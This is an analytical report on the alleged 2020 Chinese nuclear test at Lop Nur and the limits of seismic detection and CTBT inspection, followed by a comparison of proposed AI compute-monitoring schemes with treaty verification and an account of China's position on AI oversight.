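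The State Department questioned whether China was keeping to the "zero-yield" standard, but did not say that China had conducted a nuclear test. The standard forbids any explosion with a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. The same report found that Russia had carried out experiments with a nuclear yield, so the weaker wording about China was probably deliberate.

Digging and containment chambers do not settle that question, because nuclear powers also conduct subcritical experiments, which the treaty permits. In these experiments, ordinary explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States conducts them in tunnels in Nevada. In satellite images, a tunnel for a permitted experiment may look much like a tunnel for a forbidden one.

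On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, made the first direct accusation, telling the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had also prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons and had hidden its testing by "decoupling", which means setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle its seismic signal.

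Lin Jian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for American testing. National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020* reports a similar answer from the Chinese embassy in Washington. The suspicion about American motives had some basis, since President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. According to Liang, DiNanno mentioned that announcement just before accusing China. However, a political motive would not make the accusation false. As of October 2026, the United States was not known to have resumed nuclear testing.

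### The seismic evidence

On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, said the event had a magnitude of 2.75, which is often too weak for people to feel. It took place at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time, and a station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles (720 kilometres) away recorded it. According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything other than a single explosion.

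Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's Executive Secretary, said the monitoring system had detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. The system can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more, and both events were far below that level. Floyd said it was impossible to determine their cause with confidence from these data alone.

Yeaw's account of a single explosion differs from Floyd's account of two events. Both could be true, because an explosion could loosen rock that falls a few seconds later, but a convincing case for a nuclear test should explain both signals.

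NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found a small seismic signal from the Lop Nur region at the same time. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, which produces strong compressional waves, while an earthquake usually involves rock sliding along a fault, which produces stronger shear waves. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, which is consistent with an explosion.

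But small earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when analysts have good data from only one station. NORSAR could not locate the event precisely either, and concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute a nuclear test. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR that he did not see "really strong conclusive evidence".

China's own stations should have useful data. The seismic array at Lanzhou is about twice as far from Lop Nur as the Kazakh station, and Hailar is farther still, so a signal this weak may have been lost in background noise. No published account of the event reports a detection at a Chinese station. If the stations were transmitting that day, their recordings are in Vienna, and even recordings with no visible signal might help analysts set an upper limit on the event's size. The Chinese denials quoted in the press include no seismic data.

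### How much muffling could hide

A buried explosion normally crushes the rock around it and sends strong seismic waves through the ground. In a large cavity, the pressure drops before it reaches the walls, so the rock flexes more and breaks less, and the waves are weaker. An explosion with true yield *Y* and muffling factor *D* looks from a distance like one with yield *Y*/*D*.

The greatest muffling on record, in a salt dome, was by a factor of 70. A 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences put the factor for hard rock at 20 to 40. China's underground tests at Lop Nur took place in granite and other rock, so the lower range applies there. A 300-ton explosion would look like one of

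300/40 = 7.5 tons to 300/20 = 15 tons.

| True yield | Apparent yield in rock |
|---|---|
| 100 tons | 2.5–5 tons |
| 300 tons | 7.5–15 tons |
| 1,000 tons | 25–50 tons |
| 10,000 tons | 250–500 tons |

With perfect muffling, a nuclear test might therefore have to exceed 10,000 tons before the CTBTO could be sure of detecting it. But the cavity would be hard to build, because its volume must grow roughly in proportion to the yield. The tester also cannot know beforehand how well the muffling will work, which the National Academy of Sciences considered a serious technical problem for a country trying to cheat.

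Sensors can detect explosions smaller than 500 tons. At known test sites, analysts can compare new signals with recordings of old tests. Liang cites a 2020 study by two specialists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, which found that this method could lower the detection level to a few tons or less. However, detecting an event is easier than identifying it, as the June 2020 signal shows.

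The calculation can also start from the signal. Dando estimated that a magnitude of 2.75 would mean a yield of perhaps tens of tons if the event was an unmuffled nuclear explosion. For a muffled test in rock, an apparent yield of 20 tons would mean a true yield of 400 to 800 tons, and an apparent yield of 50 tons would mean 1,000 to 2,000 tons. This roughly matches Dando's estimate that muffling could have hidden an explosion of hundreds of tons or even a kiloton.

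The signal could therefore have come from a small earthquake, a modest chemical blast, a very small nuclear test or a much larger muffled one. The possibility of muffling also makes the American accusation hard to disprove, because even a weak signal is consistent with a large test. The accusation needs support from other evidence, such as radioactive gas, images of the rock removed to make a cavity, or intercepted messages. No one has publicly reported radioactive traces, and Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the United States had further intelligence.

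Such a test could have been useful to China. According to the National Academy of Sciences, explosions below 100 tons can help with safety tests and simple low-yield weapons. Explosions between 100 and 1,000 tons can help a country improve its designs and check that a compact weapon works. Because China has conducted so few tests, its scientists would learn more from each additional one than American scientists would.

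Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told NPR that satellite images show Lop Nur has gained housing, equipment and at least one new tunnel in recent years. He takes the American claim seriously, partly because it fits this activity. But the tunnel and buildings would also suit permitted experiments. The public evidence makes an explosion in June 2020 plausible but does not prove that it was nuclear.

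The United States is trying to get better at recognising muffled explosions. On 30 September 2026 it set off 16 tons of chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). If the muffling matched the National Academy's estimate for rock, the blast would have looked like one of 0.4 to 0.8 tons. The experiment may help analysts interpret old recordings, but it cannot fill gaps in the data collected in 2020.

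### What inspectors could have found

An inspection soon after the event would have had a much better chance of settling the matter than any seismic analysis. The treaty's inspectors would look for aftershocks, radioactive xenon and argon, fresh roads and debris, and changes in groundwater. If these pointed to a particular spot, the team could ask the Council for permission to drill for radioactive samples, which a simple majority can grant.

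Inspectors would have needed to act fastest to detect xenon-133. Under the treaty's timetable, they could have reached Lop Nur by the end of June 2020, while some of it remained. Argon-37 lasts longer, with a half-life of about 35 days, but after more than six years there would be none left to measure. Inspectors arriving now would have to rely on the cavity, broken rock and longer-lived radioactive material underground.

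Finding these would be difficult. An inspection area can be as large as 1,000 square kilometres, or a square about 32 kilometres on each side, and a drill hole samples only a tiny part of it. A muffled explosion leaves fewer marks on the surface. Lop Nur also contains the remains of earlier underground tests, so inspectors would have to show that any radioactivity came from a newer one. Laboratories can estimate the age of radioactive material from the proportions of its isotopes, but only if inspectors find a suitable sample.

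Debris from a recent nuclear explosion would be close to proof of a violation. A search that found nothing would be much weaker evidence of innocence, because the team might have drilled in the wrong place. Even an innocent government therefore has a reason to hesitate to accept an inspection, since it would expose its test site without being sure of clearing its name.

The United States would also have had trouble getting the inspection approved. The Kazakh recording comes from the treaty's own network, so even China's preferred rule would have allowed a request based on it. But the United States would have had only four days to persuade 30 governments, and its evidence was a faint signal that NORSAR still could not identify more than five years later. It would probably have had to share secret intelligence as well.

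### Why nobody can call an inspection

The test ban treaty's inspection clauses take effect only when the treaty enters into force, which is unlikely to happen soon. Ratification by the United States and China would not be enough, because the treaty also requires ratification by India and Pakistan, which have not signed it.

A later entry into force might not allow an inspection of the 2020 event either. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the sole purpose of an inspection is to clarify whether someone has carried out a nuclear explosion in violation of the treaty's basic ban. That ban was not in force in 2020. As a signatory, China was expected not to defeat the treaty's purpose. A nuclear test would breach that commitment, but the inspection clauses do not clearly cover such a breach.

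The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Opponents doubted that the United States could detect small secret tests or keep its arsenal reliable without testing. The Lop Nur accusation will probably reinforce the doubt about detection. The treaty's supporters can also cite the accusation, because they argue that inspectors could investigate such a case only if the treaty were in force. Floyd made this argument in his statement on the 2020 event.

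Besides Sha's objection to accepting a limit that the United States has avoided, China has a practical reason to delay ratification. If the United States resumed testing, China might want to test too, and withdrawing from a ratified treaty would draw more criticism than ending a voluntary moratorium.

Fear of inspection does less to explain why China has not ratified the test ban treaty. China could ratify without exposing Lop Nur to a search, because the treaty still could not enter into force until the United States and other holdouts ratified it. The fear would become more relevant if China's ratification were the last one needed. Until then, China's failure to ratify is weak evidence of whether it would admit inspectors.

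### Offers of visits and new sensors

Governments can arrange visits without a treaty. In 2023 the United States proposed reciprocal observation at Nevada. China did not respond, but the subject came up again after the accusation of February 2026.

A summary of a Wall Street Journal report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant describes confidential American-Chinese talks on the margins of meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. American officials pressed China to respond to the testing charge. They also proposed new monitoring, including radiation sensors and seismic instruments, and advance notice of ballistic missile launches. China firmly denied breaking the test ban.

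In October 2026 CNN reported that the two governments had also discussed reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. One source said Chinese officials had raised the idea first, according to Scripps News, which carried the story as *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. The discussions covered American nuclear weapons laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. The source said the United States would also be open to discussing visits to test sites, but did not say that China had offered access to Lop Nur.

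If the source is right, Beijing made an offer on a subject where both common explanations for its secrecy suggest it would resist. However, the talks were informal, and the claim about who began them comes from one unnamed person. Former American officials suspected China was trying to create a good atmosphere before a summit. The story appeared during a Chinese national holiday, and the embassy in Washington had not commented.

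The leaders' meetings that autumn brought no public agreement on visits. Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but announced no new arms control agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026). Xi repeated China's long-standing call for the complete destruction of nuclear weapons, according to Gândul's *Xi Jinping cere interzicerea și distrugerea completă a armelor nucleare*. The US Treasury secretary said Trump and Xi had a detailed discussion about limiting the growth of nuclear weapons, according to *Trump, Xi Had 'Robust Discussion' on Nuclear Non-Proliferation at APEC Summit* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

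The proposals would allow very different degrees of access. On a laboratory visit, the host chooses the rooms, the date and the people who answer questions. A guided visit to Lop Nur would reveal more because specialists could see some of the tunnels, but the host could still keep them away from a particular cavity. Seismic instruments left near the site would be more useful for detecting future tests, because they would record small explosions that distant stations miss or cannot identify.

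### What a refusal would show

China might refuse an inspection of Lop Nur even if it were innocent. It based its warhead designs on few nuclear tests, its military has always kept the site closed, and the United States would be asking for access that it is not itself bound to give under the CTBT. A refusal is evidence of guilt only to the extent that a guilty China would be more likely to refuse than an innocent one.

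Suppose an analyst starts by giving the accusation a 50 per cent chance of being true. The analyst thinks a guilty China would refuse an inspection 95 per cent of the time and an innocent one 80 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they reflect the strong reasons for refusal in either case. After a refusal, the chance of guilt becomes

0.95/(0.95 + 0.80) = 54 per cent.

If China agreed to an inspection, the chance of guilt would fall to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20), or 20 per cent, before the inspectors found anything. Consent would therefore be much more informative than refusal. It would be less informative six years after the event, because by then a guilty government could expect most of the evidence to have gone.

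When Washington makes a demand in public, China's silence is even less informative than a refusal, because Beijing has long rejected such demands. Its failure to answer the 2023 offer is somewhat more informative, because the United States offered to open its own site on the same terms, which partly meets the complaint about unequal treatment. If China had not conducted a test, it could have replied with conditions, such as a neutral leader for the visiting team or a ban on certain instruments. The absence of any counter-proposal suggests that China objected to access to Lop Nur itself and not only to the terms, but it is not good evidence of a test.

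The United States has not ratified the test ban treaty, which weakens the legal and moral case for demanding access and gives China an easy excuse to refuse. But this does not settle what happened in June 2020, and China could still release recordings from its own seismic stations near Lop Nur without admitting foreign visitors. Those recordings might show whether the event was an earthquake. Withholding them would be harder to excuse than refusing to admit inspectors, though a military that protects everything about its test site might withhold them anyway.

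The American proposal for new sensors could test China's attitude better than another argument over 2020. It resembles the Russian idea that China opposed in January 1996, and China's response to specific terms would show what it objects to. If China accepted identical instruments at Lop Nur and Nevada, with both governments receiving the data, its earlier objections were probably about unequal treatment. If it refused those terms but remained willing to exchange laboratory visits, it would more likely be trying to protect the test site itself.

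## How monitoring AI computing power compares with the two treaties

Compute monitoring would use methods from both treaties. Owners would declare data centres much as chemical companies declare plants, and chips would send data abroad much as monitoring stations do. The similarity is closest when inspectors count chips at a declared site and weaker when they try to determine what the chips have computed, because most of the tools for that exist only as designs.

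### What the proposals contain

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) developed the idea of monitoring AI computing power. Developers train the most capable AI models on large numbers of specialised chips that run for weeks or months, so training has a large physical footprint. Shavit therefore proposed inspecting the chips to check whether anyone had broken an agreed rule on training.

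Under this scheme, software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run, and inspectors test whether that run would have produced the snapshots. Governments also track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody can secretly stockpile them. Inspectors need to examine only a random sample of the chips.

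Later proposals have extended this into five main measures:

- Declarations, in which owners report their large data centres, how many chips each one holds and what the chips do.
- Location reports, in which a chip answers a message from a server at a known place. The delay limits how far away the chip can be.
- Sealed records, in which the operator stores an account of the data centre's work and gives inspectors only a hash, a short code calculated from that account. If the operator later alters the account, the code no longer matches.
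- Visits by inspectors to declared data centres, or a permanent presence there.
- Searches of sites that nobody has declared.

Proposals broadly agree on this list. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of chip locations and six include challenge inspections. But the eight are not fully independent, since two have the same lead author.

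*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) would limit monitoring to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. It would also use whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The use of national intelligence resembles the use of national technical means under the test ban treaty.

### How the measures match treaty procedures

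| Compute monitoring | Nearest treaty procedure | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and chip inventories | CWC declarations | What the owner admits to having |
| Location reports | IMS station data | Where a chip is |
| Sealed records | Plant records used for a CWC material balance | Whether the operator's account has changed since the work was done |
| Visits to declared data centres | Routine CWC inspection | Whether the declared chips are present and working |
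| Searches of undeclared sites | CWC challenge inspection or CTBT on-site inspection | Whether a suspected site holds chips |

Declarations of AI chips would go out of date faster than declarations of chemical plants, because owners can resell chips or move them to another building. They would also contain far more valuable information than the broad production range that an OCPF declares. Baker and colleagues propose that operators declare model weights, training data and code through technology designed to keep the contents confidential. Thresholds for individual sites are also less reliable, because several small data centres may be able to train one model together.

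Location reports rely on the speed of light. If a chip's reply arrives after a time *t*, the chip can be no farther from the server than

*d* = *ct*/2,

where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 4 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 600 kilometres. An operator can make a reply slower but not faster than light allows, so a chip can appear farther away than it is but not nearer.

A test ban station, however, records events that happen elsewhere, and stations in other countries may record them too, as the Kazakh station did in June 2020. If chips in China stopped reporting, no instrument in another country could supply the missing data, so an interruption like that of 2018–2019 would do more damage. Inspectors would at least know which chips had stopped reporting and could look for them.

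Sealed records of computation resemble the ledgers that OPCW inspectors use to account for chemicals. Inspectors can check a chemical ledger against what is in the tanks, but a finished computation leaves no stock to measure. The operator has to create the evidence while the chips are working, because inspectors can't reconstruct it later.

Visits to data centres have a similar weakness. Shavit points out that training a beneficial model and a harmful one requires the same hardware and differs at most in code and data. By looking at the racks, an inspector can confirm that the chips exist but not what they are being used for. Uppsala University (2026) therefore recommends continuous monitoring as the main method, with on-site inspection as a backup. This is closer to the test ban treaty than to the CWC, whose inspectors visit most sites for a few days.

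The comparison is weakest for searches of undeclared sites, because the accuser first has to know where to look. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, had used public sources to locate facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Governments could probably find more, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites and governments have better intelligence. But satellites may miss data centres that use less than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 advanced chips. Inspectors may also find no trace of chips in a room that once held them, whereas a nuclear test leaves radioactive debris underground.

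Baker and colleagues therefore put more weight on tracking chips from manufacture to disposal than on searching for hidden data centres, which they treat as a supplement. Such tracking resembles the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material more than anything in the CWC or the CTBT. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the IAEA comparison mechanism by mechanism.

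### Civilian and military work in the same building

Chemical equipment is dual-use, as data centres are, but operators usually have to change a plant's ingredients, and perhaps its pipes and safety equipment, before it can make a weapon. Data centre operators can switch from medical research to military planning by loading different software.

Inspectors would also have to judge whether an AI model's abilities are dangerous, a harder question than inspectors face under the two treaties. Uppsala University notes that sarin has no civilian use, so finding it largely settles whether there is a violation, whereas the same group of AI chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements and objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent.

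An agreement could avoid part of this problem by limiting something easier to measure, such as the amount of computation in a training run. Inspectors then wouldn't need to decide whether a model was dangerous. But the agreement would cover harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones.

Military use also raises the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspections could expose other secrets held at the same site. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work and that future treaties may have to cover that work. It recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

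Keeping civilian and military data centres in separate buildings would make the civilian ones easier to visit, just as separate plants make visits easier under the CWC. But if the agreement exempts the military ones, a government can move forbidden work there, and if it includes them, inspectors need access to some of the most secret computers in the country.

### Secrets that visitors could copy

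A visitor who learns how a chemical plant makes a product still needs equipment, materials and experienced staff to make it, whereas someone who copies an AI model's weights has most of the product. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The thief would still need chips to run the model, but would avoid most of the cost of training.

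An inspection could therefore harm the host much more than a visit to a chemical plant would, even if the inspectors behaved honestly, because their equipment or their knowledge of the building might help somebody else get in later.

The size of this risk depends on what the inspectors check. They can count chips and read serial numbers without connecting anything to the network, but verifying a training run requires examining the weights, data and code.

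Baker and colleagues suggest doing this on a small group of separate computers that both governments help to secure. The inspectorate would control the machines, while the host would control the outer room and everything that left it. The host's data would go in, and only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", would come out. The inspectorate would learn whether the run broke the rule but would not see the model.

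Copying also limits what an inspection can achieve. Shavit acknowledges that once someone has trained a forbidden model, they can copy its weights undetectably. OPCW inspectors know a munition is gone once they have watched its destruction, but inspectors who watch an operator delete a model cannot know whether other copies exist. Monitoring is therefore much more useful before or during training than afterwards.

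### Equipment from a rival's suppliers

Countries that host International Monitoring System (IMS) stations own and run them, and a seismometer is a fairly simple instrument. Compute monitoring equipment might sit inside the chips or on the cables between them, where it could have access to a country's most valuable models.

The chips may also come from companies in the country that wants to inspect them. A Chinese operator of American-designed chips might suspect a hidden function for spying or sabotage. American inspectors would worry that Chinese-designed chips might send false reports. Baker and colleagues single out a US–China agreement as a case where neither side could simply trust the supply chain.

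Some proposals would add to the suspicion by letting outsiders slow or disable chips used to break the rules, whereas a test ban station cannot switch off anything in its host country. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sees the obstacle to these proposals as mainly political, because the power to switch off chips would give whoever held it leverage that many states would reject.

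One solution is to leave the chips unchanged and attach separate monitoring devices. Both governments could agree on a simple published design, oversee its manufacture, and take apart a random sample of the devices to look for additions. This would also avoid replacing existing chips, which Baker and colleagues estimate would cost $120 billion for four million chips at $30,000 each.

Separate devices still contain processors that somebody has to trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which found that no single technique gives enough assurance about a chip's integrity against a highly capable adversary. The paper's design therefore needs no processor that both sides must trust. It calculates hashes of all the data entering and leaving a data centre and sends them to the inspectorate. An optical splitter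 gives the host a copy of the signal sent to the inspectorate, so the host can confirm that nothing else is going out.

The design records traffic at the edge of the data centre. This prevents the results of hidden work from leaving through the monitored cables, but does not directly prevent the work itself. The design also depends on someone watching the building to make sure there are no other connections.

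### Rules that go out of date

The significance of a given amount of computing power changes over time, whereas a tonne of nerve agent is as dangerous now as it was when the CWC entered into force. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari notes that this threshold is fixed, while the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months.

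Some researchers have recommended raising the threshold for training computation tenfold, to 10²⁶ operations. If the computation used to train leading models grows about fourfold a year, that increase would keep pace with them for only about 20 months. The CTBT negotiations took 31 months, and training computation would grow about 36-fold in that time at the same rate.

As algorithms improve, developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability, so increasingly capable models can stay below a fixed threshold and escape the rules. A rule that counts only training operations also misses improvements developers make after training and gains from letting a model use more computation when it answers questions.

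Regularly updating the thresholds would help, and Baker and colleagues expect policymakers to update them. The purpose of monitoring would be to oversee the most advanced models and give governments time to prepare defences before others can build models with the same abilities. Baker and colleagues do not think monitoring can block a given AI ability forever.

If such an agreement could be revised, however, a government that joined would not know which of its data centres it might have to open to inspection five years later. Lower thresholds would also cover smaller sites, which are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden capacity is the first part of verification to fail as violations require less computation.

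### An inspection of a declared data centre

Suppose an agreement requires governments to report every training run above a certain size. Inspectors visit a declared data centre with 20,000 chips split equally among five halls. Four halls serve companies and the fifth serves the armed forces. The site, the agreement and most of the numbers are invented, but the steps follow current proposals and the CWC's managed access rules.

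*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends how to prepare for a visit to check whether exported chips are still where they should be. Beforehand, the operator should send the inspectors a list of serial numbers, a plan of the racks, delivery records and the names of the staff who will escort them.

| What inspectors must learn | Main evidence | What the host would shield |
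|---|---|---|
| Whether the declared chips are there and working | Serial numbers and tests of a random sample | Security systems, screens and unrelated equipment |
| Whether declared work accounts for the chips' time | Power readings and total hours for each job | Customers' names and the content of their work |
| Whether the operator reported every large training run | Sealed records checked on jointly secured computers | Model weights, training data and code |

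The chip count is the easiest of the three. If a share *p* of the declared chips is missing and inspectors check *k* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one gap is about

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With a sample of 300, inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of noticing if 200 chips are missing, but only a 26 per cent chance if 20 are. This is good enough for a rule about large training runs, for which 20 chips make little difference.

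Inspectors would need to do more than read labels. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. Avellar and Grunewald report that the alleged scheme used non-working replicas to deceive inspectors, and they recommend testing whether equipment works and checking the identity of the people who show it. The team in this example could do both without seeing any customer's data.

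Accounting for the chips' time is harder. The 16,000 chips in the civilian halls provide 11.5 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If power readings can estimate their use only to within 5 per cent, 576,000 chip-hours could go undetected, equal to 800 chips running all month. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same margin would allow 5,000 to run undetected, which Baker and colleagues would regard as a large-scale cluster.

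To check the training runs, inspectors would choose sealed records at random. The host would supply the original data to the jointly secured computers, which would check that the data match the hashes and re-run parts of the work. According to Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who had misreported 0.1 per cent of its records. The inspectors would receive the results of the checks but not the data.

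Managed access would be hardest to apply in the military hall. The host might let inspectors count the chips there with the screens covered, but refuse to open any records, which would leave a fifth of the site's capacity unexplained. The CWC would require the host to resolve the concern another way, for example by letting the jointly secured computers check the military records and release only a pass or fail. If the host refused that as well, the inspectors would have to report something like the OPCW's "uncertainty", even if nothing forbidden had happened in the hall.

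### What engineers have built and tested

Ansari rated how close 20 techniques were to use and found that those most needed to verify a treaty were the least mature. The table gives Ansari's ratings for four techniques, and its description of the network recorder comes from Cankaya and colleagues' paper.

| Technique | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Usable now |
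| Location reports based on response delay | Needs engineering but no fundamental research |
| Network recorder that produces hashes | Detailed design, with a demonstration device still to be built |
| Proof that a training run took place as declared | Needs research |
| Meters inside chips that count computation | Needs research and has no working prototype |

Location reporting could start fairly soon. Some chips already have the security features needed to answer a server's messages, and Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald think such a system could be operating within about a year, though they describe it as new to export control. It would not detect chips in transit or in a warehouse before installation.

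Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their network recorder to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Meters inside chips would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips. Until then, inspectors would need other ways to check older chips.

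Some related technology has been through limited trials. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined ran confidential safety tests on a model. This showed that an outside body can test a model without taking a copy. But the participants were cooperating, and checking a government that wants to cheat would be much harder. Ansari writes that the versions of this technology for AI chips did not yet support work spread across many chips, such as large training runs.

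The same problem affects software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic. It has reached 95 per cent accuracy when operators cooperate, according to Ansari, but nobody has systematically tested it against those who try to disguise their work.

Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data centre computation today but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful but warn that many of the tools have not yet been built or tested under attack. The two forecasts are not fully independent, because Miles Brundage, a specialist in AI policy, is an author of both reports.

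The test ban treaty is a precedent for developing monitoring tools before an agreement takes effect. The CTBTO has installed, certified and operated hundreds of stations although the treaty is not in force, which has let engineers find faults while the legal stakes are low. Governments could likewise try location reports and network recorders at a few volunteer data centres, and invite hostile experts to attack the equipment. These trials would show whether the instruments work, though not how a reluctant host would behave.

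## What Beijing might accept in monitoring of AI computing power

China's government wants international rules for AI, but its main policy papers offer other countries no way to check whether China follows them. In September 2026 it agreed to a regular dialogue with the United States on AI risks, and neither government is known to have raised verification there. A forecast must therefore rely mostly on China's conduct under the chemical weapons and test ban treaties. That conduct suggests Beijing would admit inspectors to declared civilian data centres more readily than it would accept tracking in American chips, even though the inspectors would enter the building and the chips would only report their location.

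### What China has said about AI oversight

A November 2025 white paper from China's State Council Information Office includes a short section on military AI. The section says humans should control AI weapons systems and take ultimate responsibility for them, and asks major powers to develop military AI prudently. It also calls for quality control, a risk response system and ethics training. Each government could do all of this by itself, and the section does not propose inspections or declarations.

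Elsewhere in the paper, the government supports verification for biological weapons and an "internationally verifiable" treaty to stop the production of nuclear material for weapons. Beijing is therefore willing to endorse verification in principle. The paper may omit verification for AI only because no one has drafted an AI treaty yet. But China and Russia did draft a treaty against weapons in space, and it has no inspection system.

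The paper's section on cyberspace may matter more for compute monitoring. China claims jurisdiction over the "information and communications infrastructure, resources, data, and relevant activities" on its territory, which appears to cover data centres. Beijing would therefore expect to approve every device that sends data abroad, but it could also use its jurisdiction to admit foreign inspectors, as it does at chemical plants.

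China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China presented it mainly as a way to share technology with developing countries and coordinate rules, not as an inspectorate. By designing the organisation, Beijing would help write the rules, which it did not do for the early nuclear treaties. If China still left verification out, that would show that helping to write the rules is not enough to make it accept inspection.

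Beijing still prefers the UN as the main forum. In September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun stressed the UN's central role and said China was also willing to keep talking to the United States about AI, according to Xinhua. China later issued a joint statement with the Netherlands supporting multilateral governance of military AI, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad, which drew on Chinese press coverage.

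### The dispute over chip tracking

In May 2025 members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location verification in advanced chips that American companies export. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip the American company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited the American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

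This is the closest thing to a Chinese answer on location reports, but it is a poor guide to how Beijing would respond to an agreement. The bill would impose tracking through American law to support American export controls, and China would get no information about American chips in return. All three explanations predict that Beijing would object, because the Party would lose control of the data, the armed forces might find a rival's device in their computers, and the terms would be one-sided. China may also have wanted to push its companies towards domestic chips.

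China objected to hidden functions before the dispute began. In 2020, when it launched its Global Initiative on Data Security, it asked suppliers not to install backdoors in their products. Beijing could therefore, without contradicting itself, reject American tracking functions and later accept a published design that both governments had inspected.

Location reports from American chips would cover only part of China's computing power. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under licence, while it tried to develop its own. He thought China was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. As Chinese chips replace American ones, a monitoring system will increasingly depend on Chinese manufacturers,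 and the United States will have to decide whether to trust those manufacturers' hardware.

### The dialogue with the United States

China and the United States held a first session on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had already met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, so the September session was the first only in this format. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Bessent chaired it, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

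Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to establish a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They issued separate texts, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The dialogue is named the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", Trump's preferred term, in the American text and the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like his term. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

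#### Whether the November session took place

The next exchange was due by November according to the American text and in November according to the Chinese text. United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed the 27th as the date. Neither government is known to have announced that the session took place, so it is unclear whether they kept to the schedule.

Xi and Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This was apparently not the planned dialogue, since the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described that as due later in the month when it published an op-ed on 24 November.

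#### Whether anyone raised verification

The published agenda was about safety practice. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Bessent expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss human control. Such an exchange would show each government how the other says it tests models, but would not let either check whether those accounts are accurate.

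After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not start major military operations without human involvement. The understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Such a rule would be extremely hard to verify because inspectors would need to know how commanders use their software in a crisis, which they could not learn by counting chips.

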